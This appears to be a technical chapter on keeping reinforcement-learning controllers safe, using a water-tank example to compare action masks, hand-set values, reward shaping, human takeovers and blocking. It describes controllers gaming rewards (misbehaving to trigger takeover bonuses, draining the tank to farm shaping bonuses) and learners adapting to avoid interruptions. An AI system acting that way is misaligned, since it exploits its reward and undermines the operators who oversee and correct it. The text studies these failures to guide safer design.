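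Q-learning values each state as if the controller will always take the best action in the next one. This is reasonable if the controller is certain to do so, but Q-learning does the same when the controller explores. Under epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.05, a controller at level 2 empties the tank on one visit in forty, and the values at level 3 don't reflect that risk. The engineers have to allow for it by starting the critical region earlier or by masking the action that empties the tank.

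When a state has no good action left, its low value does carry back to earlier states, and the discount factor determines how far. Suppose every action in a state has the value −1,000 and the states before it offer no way to avoid it. Ignoring ordinary rewards, a discount factor of 0.1 gives a value of −100 one step back and −10 two steps back. At the top of the tank, where an ordinary step towards the brim loses 15 to 19 points, −10 is a weak warning. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value two steps back would be about −980.

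A reward penalty enters the table only at the step where the harm occurs, and learning must carry it back to earlier steps. Because the valve needs three steps to close, the controller's last chance to prevent an overflow is at level 17, four steps before the water spills. With a discount factor of 0.1, an extra penalty of 1,000 points for the overflow lowers the value of leaving the valve open at level 17 by only 0.1³ × 1,000 = 1 point. After full training, leaving the valve open is only 1.04 points worse than closing it, and softmax with a temperature of 1 would leave it open on 26% of visits. Freezing the value of leaving the valve open at level 17 at −100 would avoid this, because the frozen value applies directly to that choice.

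Masks can cause a smaller problem. If the program removes closing from the choices at level 2, the entry for closing never changes from its starting value of 0. But the update for level 3 may still use that 0 as the highest value at level 2, and so overestimate how good level 2 is. With a discount factor of 0.1, the error for opening the valve at level 3 is about 1.5 points. Taking the maximum only over the actions that the mask allows prevents this error.

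Abel and colleagues compared a penalty with blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of the game Pong. They added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. One learner had only this penalty to discourage speeding, while a program blocked the other from exceeding the limit. After 400,000 actions the two performed almost equally well, but over the whole period the total return of the learner without blocking was about five times worse. The penalty eventually worked, but only after the learner had broken the limit many times, and in a real plant each of those violations could have been an accident.

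Removing actions can also speed up learning. In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with one passenger to collect and deliver. A program prevented the taxi from dropping the passenger anywhere except at the destination, so the learner never had to explore the many situations that follow a wrong drop-off. Q-learning collected more reward in the same number of episodes with this rule than without it.

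### How accurate the person has to be

So far the engineer has known which action is worse. Abel and colleagues also considered a person who can only estimate action values. Suppose each estimate, Q_H, is within β of the true value, Q*, which assumes the controller acts as well as possible afterwards. In each state, their rule prunes, or masks, every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. They proved that the rule never prunes the best action, and that every action it keeps is at most 4β worse than the best.

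To see why the best action survives, call it a* and let b be the action with the highest estimate:

1. The estimate for a* is at least Q*(s, a*) − β, because no error exceeds β.
2. Since a* is truly the best, Q*(s, a*) is at least Q*(s, b).
3. The true value of b is at least Q_H(s, b) − β.
4. Together, these give Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 2β, so the rule keeps a*.

The argument for the 4β limit is similar. Let c be any action that the rule keeps:

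1. The true value of c is at least Q_H(s, c) − β.
2. Because the rule kept c, Q_H(s, c) is at least the highest estimate minus 2β.
3. The highest estimate is at least Q_H(s, a*), which is at least Q*(s, a*) − β.
4. Adding the three allowances gives Q*(s, c) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4β.

At level 2 on the last step of a peak, the true values are −15.1 for opening and −33.9 for closing, a difference of 18.8. The rule is certain to remove closing only if 4β is less than this difference, so the person's margin of error, β, must be below 4.7. If an engineer estimates −18 for opening and −31 for closing, and is sure of being within 4 points, the cut-off is −18 − 8 = −26 and the rule removes closing. If the estimates are −20 and −30 and the engineer allows for errors of 5, the cut-off is −20 − 10 = −30 and closing stays available. In both cases, the estimates are within the stated margin of the true values.

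The theorem limits lost reward, which can differ from harm. With the slow valve at level 17, a discount factor of 0.1 and no extra penalty, leaving the valve open is about 0.04 points worse than closing it. To be certain of removing the option of leaving it open, the engineers would have to estimate both values to within 0.01 points. With the 1,000-point penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is about 970 points, and errors of up to 240 points would be acceptable. The engineers should therefore correct the reward and the discount factor before they rely on this rule.

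Abel and colleagues also claim more than they prove. Their theorem states that the controller's whole policy is never worth more than 4β less than the best policy. But the proof covers a single action followed by perfect behaviour. A controller that is still learning could make a mistake of 4β on every step, and the discounted total would then be

4β + 4βγ + 4βγ² + … = 4β/(1 − γ)

A machine with one state and two settings shows that this can happen. The first setting gives a reward of 0 on every step and the second gives −4β, so their true action values are 0 and −4β. If a person estimates these values at −β and −3β, both estimates are within β of the truth and differ by exactly 2β, so the rule keeps the second setting. A controller that always uses it loses 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is 4.4β when the discount factor γ is 0.1 and 400β when it is 0.99. The limit for each action still holds,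 and a controller can eventually learn to use the best action because it remains available. But the stated limit on the policy fails during learning, when people are most likely to rely on it.

Even with the corrected bound, the person still has to know β, which must cover every action in every state. An operator can usually say that closing the valve at level 2 is unacceptable, but is less likely to know the discounted future reward to within 4.7 points. For the few listed critical states, a direct rule requires much less from the operator. The theorem is more useful for removing actions that are merely poor.

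### Shaping rewards instead of writing values

An engineer without access to the table may still be able to change the rewards, but careless changes can create new dangers. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and an engineer worried about an empty tank adds 30 points whenever the controller opens the valve at level 4 or below. Under normal demand, the controller can then alternate between levels 4 and 5, collecting the bonus every two steps. These bonuses are worth so much more than the rewards for keeping the tank half full that the best policy from level 10 is to drain the tank to those levels and collect them.

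Potential-based shaping avoids such loops. It adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward at each step, where φ(s) is a score, called the potential, for state s. Over a series of steps, the discounted additions cancel, except for the score of the first state and the heavily discounted score of the last. The controller can't change the first score, and it can't gain by going round in a circle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. Their guarantee doesn't cover the 1,000-point penalty for an overflow, but the engineers who add it want to change the best policy, because the original reward gives too little weight to the harm.

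Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping and starting values are equivalent in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He compared two Q-learning controllers. One starts with an ordinary table and receives shaped rewards. The other receives ordinary rewards, but its table starts with φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, each update changes their tables by the same amount.

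The proof compares the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence in the two controllers. In the first, the shaping reward adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to this gap. In the second, every entry for the next state includes the same φ(s′), which adds γφ(s′) to the gap without changing which action has the highest value. The old estimate includes φ(s), so subtracting it contributes −φ(s). The gap is therefore the same in both controllers, and by induction their tables always differ by exactly φ. This difference is the same for every action in a state, and epsilon-greedy and softmax depend only on differences between actions, so both controllers choose actions in the same way.

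The result gives another way to check Welham's claim about zeros. His reward, U(s′) − U(s), is the same as

(1 − γ)U(s′) + γU(s′) − U(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with U as the potential. By Wiewiora's theorem, Welham's controller with a table of zeros behaves exactly like one that earns 0.9U(s′) per step and starts with U(s) in every entry. At level 2, that equivalent controller starts with 36 for both opening and closing, although closing is worth only about 2.1 on this scale. The zero for closing in Welham's table is therefore equivalent to a starting value of 36 for an action that empties the tank, which is a false positive.

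Ordinary shaping still cannot single out the dangerous action. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) presents two ways of turning scores for individual actions into advice for the controller. An engineer who can edit a table has little need for either, since writing −100 into one entry is simpler. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly when the states are discrete. Shaping remains useful when the supplier has sealed the controller or when the state is continuous. A neural network has no separate entry to edit, as the next section explains.

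Wiewiora also warns that when a controller has to find a goal, pessimistic starting values, meaning values below the true ones, can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a predictable environment, optimistic values keep that growth polynomial. An engineer who lowers the values of whole regions to be safe may therefore prevent the controller from learning anything useful. Hand-set low values work best when they apply only to the excluded actions and leave the alternatives attractive.

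### Operator warnings in a water network

*A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT with Human Operators* (Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2020) applies two of these techniques to a simulation of the water supply in Arlington County, Virginia. It divides the county into 119 neighbourhoods and uses Q-learning to find a route for water from the Potomac river to the airport. The state is the neighbourhood the water has reached, and the action is the choice of which bordering neighbourhood to send it to next. The paper calculates the cost of each move from records of 1,816 leaks over five years, including the time and money spent on repairs. Since the table stores costs, low values are good.

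In their scenario, doctors report an unusual number of children with stomach illness, and the water authority suspects contamination. Preliminary tests take several hours and full results at least a day. Until then, the operators know which neighbourhoods are under suspicion, but the controller has no sensor for this. The program works through the leak records in windows of 30. At the start of each window, the operator can mark neighbourhoods. The controller then trains for 100 rounds, proposes a route and recommends isolating the marked neighbourhoods until the test results arrive.

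The operator's marks can affect learning in two ways. In the first, the operator adds a cost to dangerous neighbourhoods or adjusts the costs of ones now believed safe. Grammatopoulou and colleagues call this reward shaping, although it doesn't use potentials and is meant to change which route is best. In the second, the program removes dangerous neighbourhoods from the available moves and also adds the operator's cost. This method only lets the operator mark places as dangerous, not as safe.

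Whether an operator penalises a suspect neighbourhood or removes it matters when the alternative routes are poor. If the operator adds a penalty of 50 and the best detour would add 60, the route will still go through the neighbourhood. Removing the neighbourhood prevents this, but if the removed neighbourhoods form a barrier between the river and the airport, no route remains. Penalties would still allow the least bad route.

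Neither method relies on lasting preset values. The program resets its main table to zero at the start of every window, and Grammatopoulou and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 1, which would overwrite a preset value on the first trial. The operator's knowledge persists only because the program reapplies it in each window, which suits warnings that may be withdrawn the next day.

Resetting the table to zero could have caused the same problem as in the water tank, since an untried move would appear to have no cost. The program avoids this by choosing the final route from a second table, which starts with very large costs. These starting costs are in effect a pessimistic preset for every move that training has never tried.

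Grammatopoulou and colleagues used real leak records but generated the operators' warnings at random, so the study doesn't show whether real operators would mark the right neighbourhoods. They report that the two methods gave very similar routes and were equally effective at limiting the spread of contamination, but the routes they present come from different time windows with different leaks and warnings, so they are hard to compare directly. They prefer removing moves because it demands less of the operator, but no operators took part, so they couldn't test this.

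## Setting action values by hand in a neural network

An engineer cannot directly set an action's value to −100 in a neural network, because the network computes all its outputs from the same weights. The engineer has to train the network to output that value, which also changes its estimates at other states.

A very small example shows how far the change can spread. Suppose the tank's controller receives only the water level and estimates the value of opening the valve as

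Q(open) = w × (level / 20) + b

Both weights, w and b, start at zero. To warn the controller about an overflow, the engineer wants its estimate for opening the valve at level 20 to be −100. A standard training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and at level 20 the two effects are equal, so both weights become −50. This gives −100 at level 20, but it also lowers the estimate to −75 at level 10 and −55 at level 2. In peak demand, opening the valve at level 2 is the only way to keep water in the tank. If the estimate for closing is still zero, the controller will close the valve instead, and the tank will empty.

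Later training can also erase the warning. Suppose the controller then spends its time at level 10, where the true value of opening the valve is about −0.9. Correcting the estimate there moves w to about −20 and b to about 9, which also raises the estimate at level 20 from −100 to −11. This happens even though the controller has not returned to level 20, whereas a table entry for that level would still be −100.

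Networks in practical use have thousands of weights or more, so they can fit different values at different levels. This makes the spill-over less crude but harder to predict. Engineers cannot freeze one output without freezing weights that the other outputs depend on. They can instead keep the hand-set value among the training examples, so that the program repeatedly fits the network to it alongside ordinary experience.

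### Proxy Value Propagation

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method that uses repeated fitting of this kind and no reward. A person supervises the controller while it learns, and each takeover produces two target values.

1. The controller chooses an action. If the person does not object, the program carries it out and stores the state, the action and the next state in a "novice buffer".
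2. If the person objects, they press a button and take control. The program stores both the person's action and the one it replaced in a separate "human buffer".
3. The program labels the person's action +1 and the replaced action −1, and trains the network to output those values.
4. Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, spreads the values to states where nobody took over.
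5. The controller chooses whichever action now has the highest value.

Step 3 reduces the label loss, where a_h is the human action and a_n the replaced one:

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

Step 4 reduces the temporal-difference loss:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′))²

The program averages the label loss over the takeovers and the temporal-difference loss over all stored steps, then trains the network on the sum. Q̂ is a copy of the network that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady. Apart from using this copy, the second expression is the squared gap from the Q-learning update with the reward left out.

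Suppose the tank's operator takes over at level 20 and closes the valve. Closing gets the label +1 and opening gets −1. One step earlier, the controller had opened the valve at level 19 and the operator had not intervened. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Peng and colleagues used in their driving tests, the target for that action is 0.99 times the highest value at level 20, or 0.99. Opening at level 18 gets a target of about 0.98. The controller therefore learns to close the valve when the tank is full, but also to keep filling the tank until then. If the network fitted these targets exactly and had no others, the level would alternate between 19 and 20. The operator would have to take over at lower levels too before the controller learned to stay near 10.

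### Labels instead of rewards

A simpler design would give a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each action the person replaced. Peng and colleagues rejected it because a Q-learning update needs the state that followed the action, and a replaced action never reaches the environment. The program therefore cannot calculate a target for the replaced action. Only the +1 remains, and the controller can earn it by misbehaving until the person takes over. In a preliminary experiment, the controller learned nothing however much the person intervened.

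The controller has a large incentive to keep the operator in charge. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing so forever would earn it 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, while never needing help would earn it none. A label instead moves the value of the human action towards 1, and the controller can obtain that value by taking the same action itself.

The label loss is closely related to conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of past data. In such data, a network may give a very high value to an action that nobody tried, and no later trial corrects it. Conservative Q-learning therefore lowers the values of actions the controller favours and raises those of actions in the data. Multiplying out the label loss gives

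Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2[Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + 2

The bracket is the conservative part because it lowers the value of the replaced action and raises the value of the human one. On its own, it would push the network to widen the gap between these values without limit. The two squared terms prevent this by keeping the values near +1 and −1. When Peng and colleagues removed the squared terms in one of their driving simulators, the success rate fell from 73% to 27%.

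### Experiments in grid worlds and driving simulators

All the experiments ran in software. Three of the environments were driving simulators: MetaDrive, CARLA and a modified version of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The fourth, MiniGrid, is a grid world where the controller has to find a door, open it and reach a goal. The supervisors were five college students with driving licences and experience of video games, who practised until they had completed at least ten successful runs.

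The table gives the MetaDrive results for keyboard supervision. SAC and TD3 are standard actor-critic methods that learn from a reward without human supervision. HG-DAgger and IWR imitate the person's actions, and HACO is an earlier takeover method that does not bound its values.

| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |
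| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 13.9% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |

Proxy Value Propagation matched the best unsupervised method with one twenty-fifth as much experience and far fewer crashes. In CARLA, it succeeded in 73% of runs after 24,000 steps, and a human controlled 6,600 of them. IWR succeeded in 60% of runs with 5,700 human steps. In Grand Theft Auto V, Proxy Value Propagation needed 1,200 human steps and 16 minutes. It also solved the MiniGrid task, which an ordinary deep Q-network failed to do.

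These results are less reassuring for an operator who cannot accept a single accident. The car crashed 77 times in training with a person watching, and the finished controller averaged 0.9 crashes per run on the new maps. Peng and colleagues reported results for the best saved version of each controller, which they found by running the saved versions without supervision, something a plant could do only in simulation. They gave no spread for the other human-supervised methods in the table, which suggests that each ran only once.

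Two further tests show that the method needs both the temporal-difference loss and balanced training batches. Without the loss, success in MetaDrive fell to 22%, so labels at the takeover states were not enough by themselves. The program takes half of every training batch from the human buffer because the controller sometimes lost the ability to accelerate at the start of a run. The person had demonstrated this several times, but those few steps were rare among the stored data. Without this balance, success in CARLA fell to 33%. Dangerous states in a plant are even rarer, so hand-set values there would need the same balancing.

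### Later versions

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, by Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), moved the method from simulation to physical robots. It keeps the labels of +1 and −1 and adds a loss that trains the controller to imitate the person's actions directly. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned from about 2,000 steps, or seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the wheeled robot made an emergency stop in all 20 trials and passed fixed obstacles in 85% of trials. A robot that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 trials 12% of the time, so 20 successes are weak evidence of safety.

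A takeover labels only the state where it happens, so the person may have to correct the same mistake again a moment later. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where the rejected action would have led and train the controller to prefer the person's action in the next few predicted states as well. In MetaDrive with human supervisors, the method reached 76% success after 10,000 steps with 2,900 human steps, compared with 46% and 4,900 for Proxy Value Propagation.

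For a tank, this would let one correction at level 17 also cover levels 18 to 20 without the water having to reach them. The method assumes that the person would take the same action in each predicted state, which becomes less likely the further ahead the prediction goes. Cai and colleagues got the best results with four predicted steps, which is less than half a second of driving. All their experiments were in simulation.

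In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined the backward spread of value that would lead the controller to fill the tank to its brim. They ran Q-learning on a 20-by-20 grid with a simulated human supervisor and gave a bonus for each of the supervisor's actions. The bonus spread back to the states before each takeover, where the controller had been going wrong, until following the learned values no longer led to the goal.

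Their remedy uses two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The other critic adds the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the task critic, so its updates do not pass the bonus back to earlier states. In simulated robot tasks, success stayed stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that the bonus still spreads to similar states and actions through the network's shared weights.

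The closest equivalent to a frozen value comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, who trained a real robot arm on tasks such as inserting a plug and assembling gears. When a person marks a state as unrecoverable, the program assigns it the return of a robot that pays a cost c on each of the next h steps and never succeeds:

F = −c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(h−1))

The program trains the networks to output F at the marked state. If an action leads to that state, the program also uses F in the action's target instead of the network's own estimate. The network's output at the marked state may still drift, but this error cannot affect that target, and the warning still propagates to earlier actions. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and h = 100, F is about −63.

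Luo and colleagues report 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes of active training and final success rates of 91.7% to 100%. Those figures are for the whole method, which has several other parts. Their robot has to reach an unrecoverable state before anyone can mark it, which is acceptable when the failure is a dropped plug but not when it is a flood. Engineers at a plant could instead choose the states to mark from their list of critical states or from a simulation. They would also have to change F, which depends only on time lost and is the same for every kind of failure.

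### What the labels leave out in a plant

A label of −1 shows that a person disliked an action, but not how much harm it would have done. An operator who stops the controller from switching the valve too often gives the same label as one who prevents a flood. This matters when every choice does some harm. Frozen values can rank an overflow as worse than an empty tank, which is impossible if both are labelled −1. More negative labels for worse harms could also provide this ranking, but with more spill-over.

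The +1 label also has a weakness, because it assumes that the person acted well. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising simulated robots and used a separately trained estimate of action values to compare each correction with the action it replaced. The human action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The participants knew how to operate the robots, and they usually took over when progress had stalled, so they often doubted the robot's last few seconds of behavior rather than a single action.

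Peng and colleagues also treat steps without a takeover as consistent with the person's preferences. But an operator who sees the tank at its target level just before a peak has no reason to object when the controller keeps the valve closed. By the time the tank is running dry, none of the actions the operator can still label will help.

Reaction times add to the problem. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Such differences hardly matter for a tank with 15-minute steps, but in a fast process an operator could assign the −1 to the wrong action.

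Peng and colleagues do prove a limit on how many undesired actions occur during supervised training. Let m be the share of steps on which the person lets an undesired action pass, e the rate at which the person's own actions are undesired, and i the share of steps under human control. Their limit on the discounted number of undesired actions is

(m + e × i) / (1 − γ)

The proof multiplies e by i, which is valid only if people make no more mistakes during takeovers than at other times. Takeovers tend to happen in emergencies, when mistakes are more likely. Without that assumption, the limit is (m + e)/(1 − γ). With m at 0.001, e at 0.01, i at 0.37 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises from 0.47 to 1.1. Both limits apply only while the person is supervising. They guarantee nothing about the controller acting alone in a state it has never seen, where the network outputs whatever its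 weights happen to produce.

### Keeping the mask outside the network

If engineers already know that an action is unacceptable, the network does not need to learn this. They can put an action mask in ordinary code between the network and the plant. The network calculates a value for each action, the code checks the sensor readings against a list of critical states and removes the unacceptable actions, and the controller chooses from the rest. If a valve can take any position, the code limits the range of positions instead. Teegavarapu and colleagues use this kind of limit on one of their real robots, clipping every commanded movement to a safe region even though a person is also watching.

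Retraining the network does not change the mask. In the small example, the estimate for opening the valve at level 20 rose from −100 to −11, but a rule against opening at a reading of 15 or higher would still hold. The mask also removes the need to train the network to output −100, which avoids the damage to the estimate at level 2. For this to work, the code has to read the sensors directly and use nothing the network computes.

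As with a table, the training program needs the same mask in its max term. It must also record the action that reached the plant, or the network would learn to associate one action's results with another action.

ReF-HIL has what Luo and colleagues call a fence, which resembles a mask. It keeps the controller near actions that people have taken in similar states, and gives actions outside that region a lower value than a reference action. But a network learns the fence's boundary, so the boundary can be wrong in unfamiliar states and can change during training.

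### Adding a learned estimate of risk

A mask covers only the states that someone listed. A safety critic, a second network trained only to predict harm, can give some warning in other states. Its training target for an action is 1 if the step causes harm. Otherwise, the target is the lowest risk estimate for any action in the next state, multiplied by the safety critic's own discount factor. The controller then avoids actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

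The separate discount factor helps with distant harms such as the empty tank, which Welham's discount factor of 0.1 gives almost no weight. At level 10, three steps before a 12-step peak, a safety critic with a discount factor of 0.99 and accurate estimates would assign a risk of 0.99¹³, or about 0.88, to keeping the valve closed and a risk of 0 to opening it. Because the risk estimate excludes ordinary rewards, many small gains also cannot offset a likely flood.

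GAINS estimates risk without a second network. Its critics predict a range of possible returns for each action instead of one average. It also penalizes takeovers, but through a reward of −1 for the step just before the person takes control. The controller's action at that step was carried out, so the program has data on what followed and can calculate a target. The controller samples several actions and carries out the one whose worst predicted returns are highest. Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on simulated and real robot arms and report a success rate 22% higher than that of an earlier method that also learns from the timing of takeovers. The same critics also predict rewards for success, so they do not give a separate probability of harm that an engineer could compare with a limit.

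Another option is to train the value estimate first and then freeze it. *UniIntervene* (2026) does this for robots with a separate value network, which helps decide when to intervene and which state to return to. Later training cannot erase what the network has learned, but freezing also prevents it from learning about new conditions. The network also measures progress towards completing a task, whereas controlling a water tank is an ongoing task with no end point.

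A safety critic needs examples of harm, and a well-run plant produces almost none. Engineers can generate them in simulation, which may be wrong, or use takeovers as a substitute, which have the errors in timing and judgement already described. The safety critic is itself a network, so changing its estimate for one state can also change its estimates for others, and further training may change them again. A sensible arrangement is to apply the mask first, then let the safety critic remove more actions but never restore one that the mask has excluded. If the safety critic rejects all the remaining actions, the controller sends the fallback action for that state.

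## Blocking dangerous actions during operation

An action mask covers only the dangers that engineers listed in advance. A person can catch others by watching the controller and judging each action before it reaches the plant. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, turned this kind of supervision into a procedure and tried it on three Atari games. Each step goes as follows:

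1. The controller receives the state and proposes an action.
2. The person accepts the action or blocks it.
3. The program sends the accepted action to the plant, or a fallback action in place of a blocked one.
4. The plant moves to its next state.
5. The program gives the learner a record of the step, usually with a penalty if the person blocked the proposal.
6. The program also logs the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.

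Engineers keep the log so that they can eventually replace the person with a blocker, a classifier that predicts whether the person would have blocked a given action in a given state. Once the log holds enough examples, they train the blocker on it. The blocker then replaces the person and stays in use even after the controller has finished learning. The procedure works without access to the controller's internals.

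### Choosing the fallback action

Saunders and colleagues chose a different fallback for each game. In Pong, the program always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the proposed movement and removed the shot. In Road Runner, it sent nothing, penalized the controller, and made it choose again, repeating this until the controller proposed an acceptable action. The program never blocked the action that the blocker rated least likely to be catastrophic, so that the controller would always have a legal move.

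The Pong method doesn't suit the water tank. Closing the valve is the right fallback at level 20, but at level 2 during peak demand it empties the tank. The program therefore has to look up the fallback for each state, as in the tank's list of critical states.

Making the controller choose again works only if the plant can safely wait. For example, when the slow valve is open at level 17, leaving it open is the catastrophic action. If the program withholds that command, the valve still stays open and the tank will overflow.

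The Road Runner rule of never blocking the least suspicious action also has a drawback. In the earlier conflict at a reading of 15, where the safety margins exclude both valve settings, it would let through whichever setting looked less like the actions people had blocked before. Engineers should instead choose the fallback themselves and store it. If nobody has answered by the time the plant needs a command, the program should send that fallback.

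### What to report to the learner

Suppose the tank has an instant valve and is full during normal demand. The controller's table is all zeros, and it proposes to open the valve. The person blocks this, and the program closes the valve instead. The level falls from 20 to 19, which gives an ordinary reward of +19. The program could report this step in several ways. The table shows how each report changes the controller's two entries for level 20, with a penalty of −200, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.1.

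| Report to the learner | New value of opening | New value of closing |
|---|---|---|
| Opened, still at 20, reward −200 | −100 | 0 |
| Opened, now at 19, reward −200 | −100 | 0 |
| Closed, now at 19, reward +19 | 0 | +9.5 |
| Opened, now at 19, reward +19 | +9.5 | 0 |

Abel and colleagues used the "still at 20" form in their lava game. In the tank this message is false. The penalty is so large that the error hardly affects the entry, but it damages the next decision. For example, at level 10, three steps before a peak, the controller proposes to keep the valve closed and the person opens it. The true state is now level 11, two steps before the peak. If the controller is told that nothing has changed, its count of the steps left is one too high. After two such blocks, it would be preparing for a peak three steps away when the peak was one step away. A controller that uses trends would also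 go wrong, because a repeated reading looks like a level that has stopped changing.

Abel and colleagues' program avoids this problem in a game by requesting another action from the controller before anything moves. A plant can do the same if an automatic rule blocks the actions, because the level is still 20 a few milliseconds later, but not if a person has to judge each new proposal.

Reporting the true next state with a penalty, as Saunders and colleagues did, gives the controller the plant's current state. But the report still attributes the fall in the tank's level to the blocked action, opening the valve. Q-learning stores only the value of each action in each state, so the penalty outweighs this error. A controller that learns a model of the plant's physics would wrongly learn that opening the valve drains a full tank. Saunders and colleagues recognised that frequent blocking in effect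 changes the environment in which the controller learns, but they found no sign that it slowed learning.

The penalty for a catastrophe must also outweigh any reward the controller could gain by causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers set it higher than the best total return the controller could achieve. In Space Invaders, the learning program clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than for any other setback. Engineers who use standard learning code should check for such clipping before they rely on a penalty.

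The "closed, now at 19" report records the person's action as the controller's own. HIL-SERL, a method for training robots with human corrections, stores takeovers in this way. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, likewise trained a simulated drone on a mixture of human demonstrations and interventions. Everything in the report is true, but it omits the blocked action. At level 20 this does no harm, because closing now has a higher value than opening. At level 2 in peak demand, the person opens the valve, and the entry for opening falls below the entry for closing, which is still zero. A controller that picks the highest value will then propose closing on every later visit, and somebody will have to block it each time.

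The last row of the table is the one to avoid, because it pairs the controller's proposed action with the results of the person's intervention. The values of opening and closing would both settle at about +20.9, so the controller would propose an action that causes an overflow on half its visits to a full tank. If the blocking ever stopped, the tank would overflow.

Q-learning handles each record separately, so the program can store two records for one blocked step. One contains the executed action and its true result, while the other contains the blocked action with the penalty and no next state, as if the run had ended there. The table then holds +9.5 for closing and −100 for opening, and neither record contains a false reading. In a neural network, the labelled values from takeovers described in the previous section serve a similar purpose. RLIF, another method for robots, gives a negative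 reward when a takeover begins, so it doesn't have to assume that the person's action was good.

### How interventions bias learning

Accurate records can still mislead a learner if people intervene often. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average trip outside therefore earns 0.5. Because the robot learns from the interventions as if they were part of the job, it has a reason to stay indoors, even though the designers wanted the boxes brought in.

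Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the best behaviour even while the controller is doing something else. Sarsa, a close relative, is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the behaviour that actually takes place. Its update uses the value of the action taken in the next state, even if a person imposed that action, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value available in that state.

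Suppose that during a heatwave the operators want more water in reserve, so whenever the level is 11 in normal demand they override the controller and fill the tank to 12. Moving away from the target carries a 3-point penalty. At level 10, Q-learning gives opening and closing the same value, about −0.91, because its estimate is based on the controller going straight back to 10 afterwards. Sarsa includes the effect of the override, so it gives opening a lower value, about −1.27. Although the operators wanted more water, a controller trained with Sarsa would therefore learn to hold less, closing the valve at level 10 and keeping the tank between 9 and 10.

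Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interventions do not prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without any further interventions. They proved that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa does not. They proposed fixing Sarsa by calculating the update with an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the imposed action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that this approach relies on overriding the action rather than forcing the learner to stay in the same state. It therefore does not cover a system that responds to a blocked action by reporting that nothing changed and giving the learner a penalty.

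The proof cannot be applied to catastrophic actions because it requires the controller to keep trying every action in every state. The program therefore cannot intervene every time, and the chance that it intervenes can only approach certainty. In one schedule that meets this condition, on the nth visit to a state the controller explores with probability 1/√n and the program lets an action through with probability 1/√n. For a full tank with two actions, the chance of an overflow on the nth visit is then 1/(2n). This adds up to between three and four expected overflows in the first thousand visits, and the total never stops growing. Safe interruptibility is useful for temporary interventions, such as the extra filling in the heatwave. A block on overflows has to be permanent and work every time, and the controller does not need an accurate value for an action it can never take.

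Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it ignores interventions. The repaired version of Sarsa is on-policy but ignores them, as Q-learning does when the record contains the action that reached the plant. If the record instead contains the action the controller proposed, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the plant's behaviour and adapts to it.

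Designers can use this to decide what the controller should adapt to. When an operator overrides the valve, the record should contain the executed action, so that the controller doesn't learn to depend on the operator or avoid them. When the valve sticks, the record should contain the command, so that the controller learns to allow for the fault. Planned maintenance needs a different approach. Orseau and Armstrong note that a learner should prepare for a scheduled interruption, but their method doesn't provide for this. In the tank, the engineers could add the time until the shutdown to the state, as they did with the time until the next peak.

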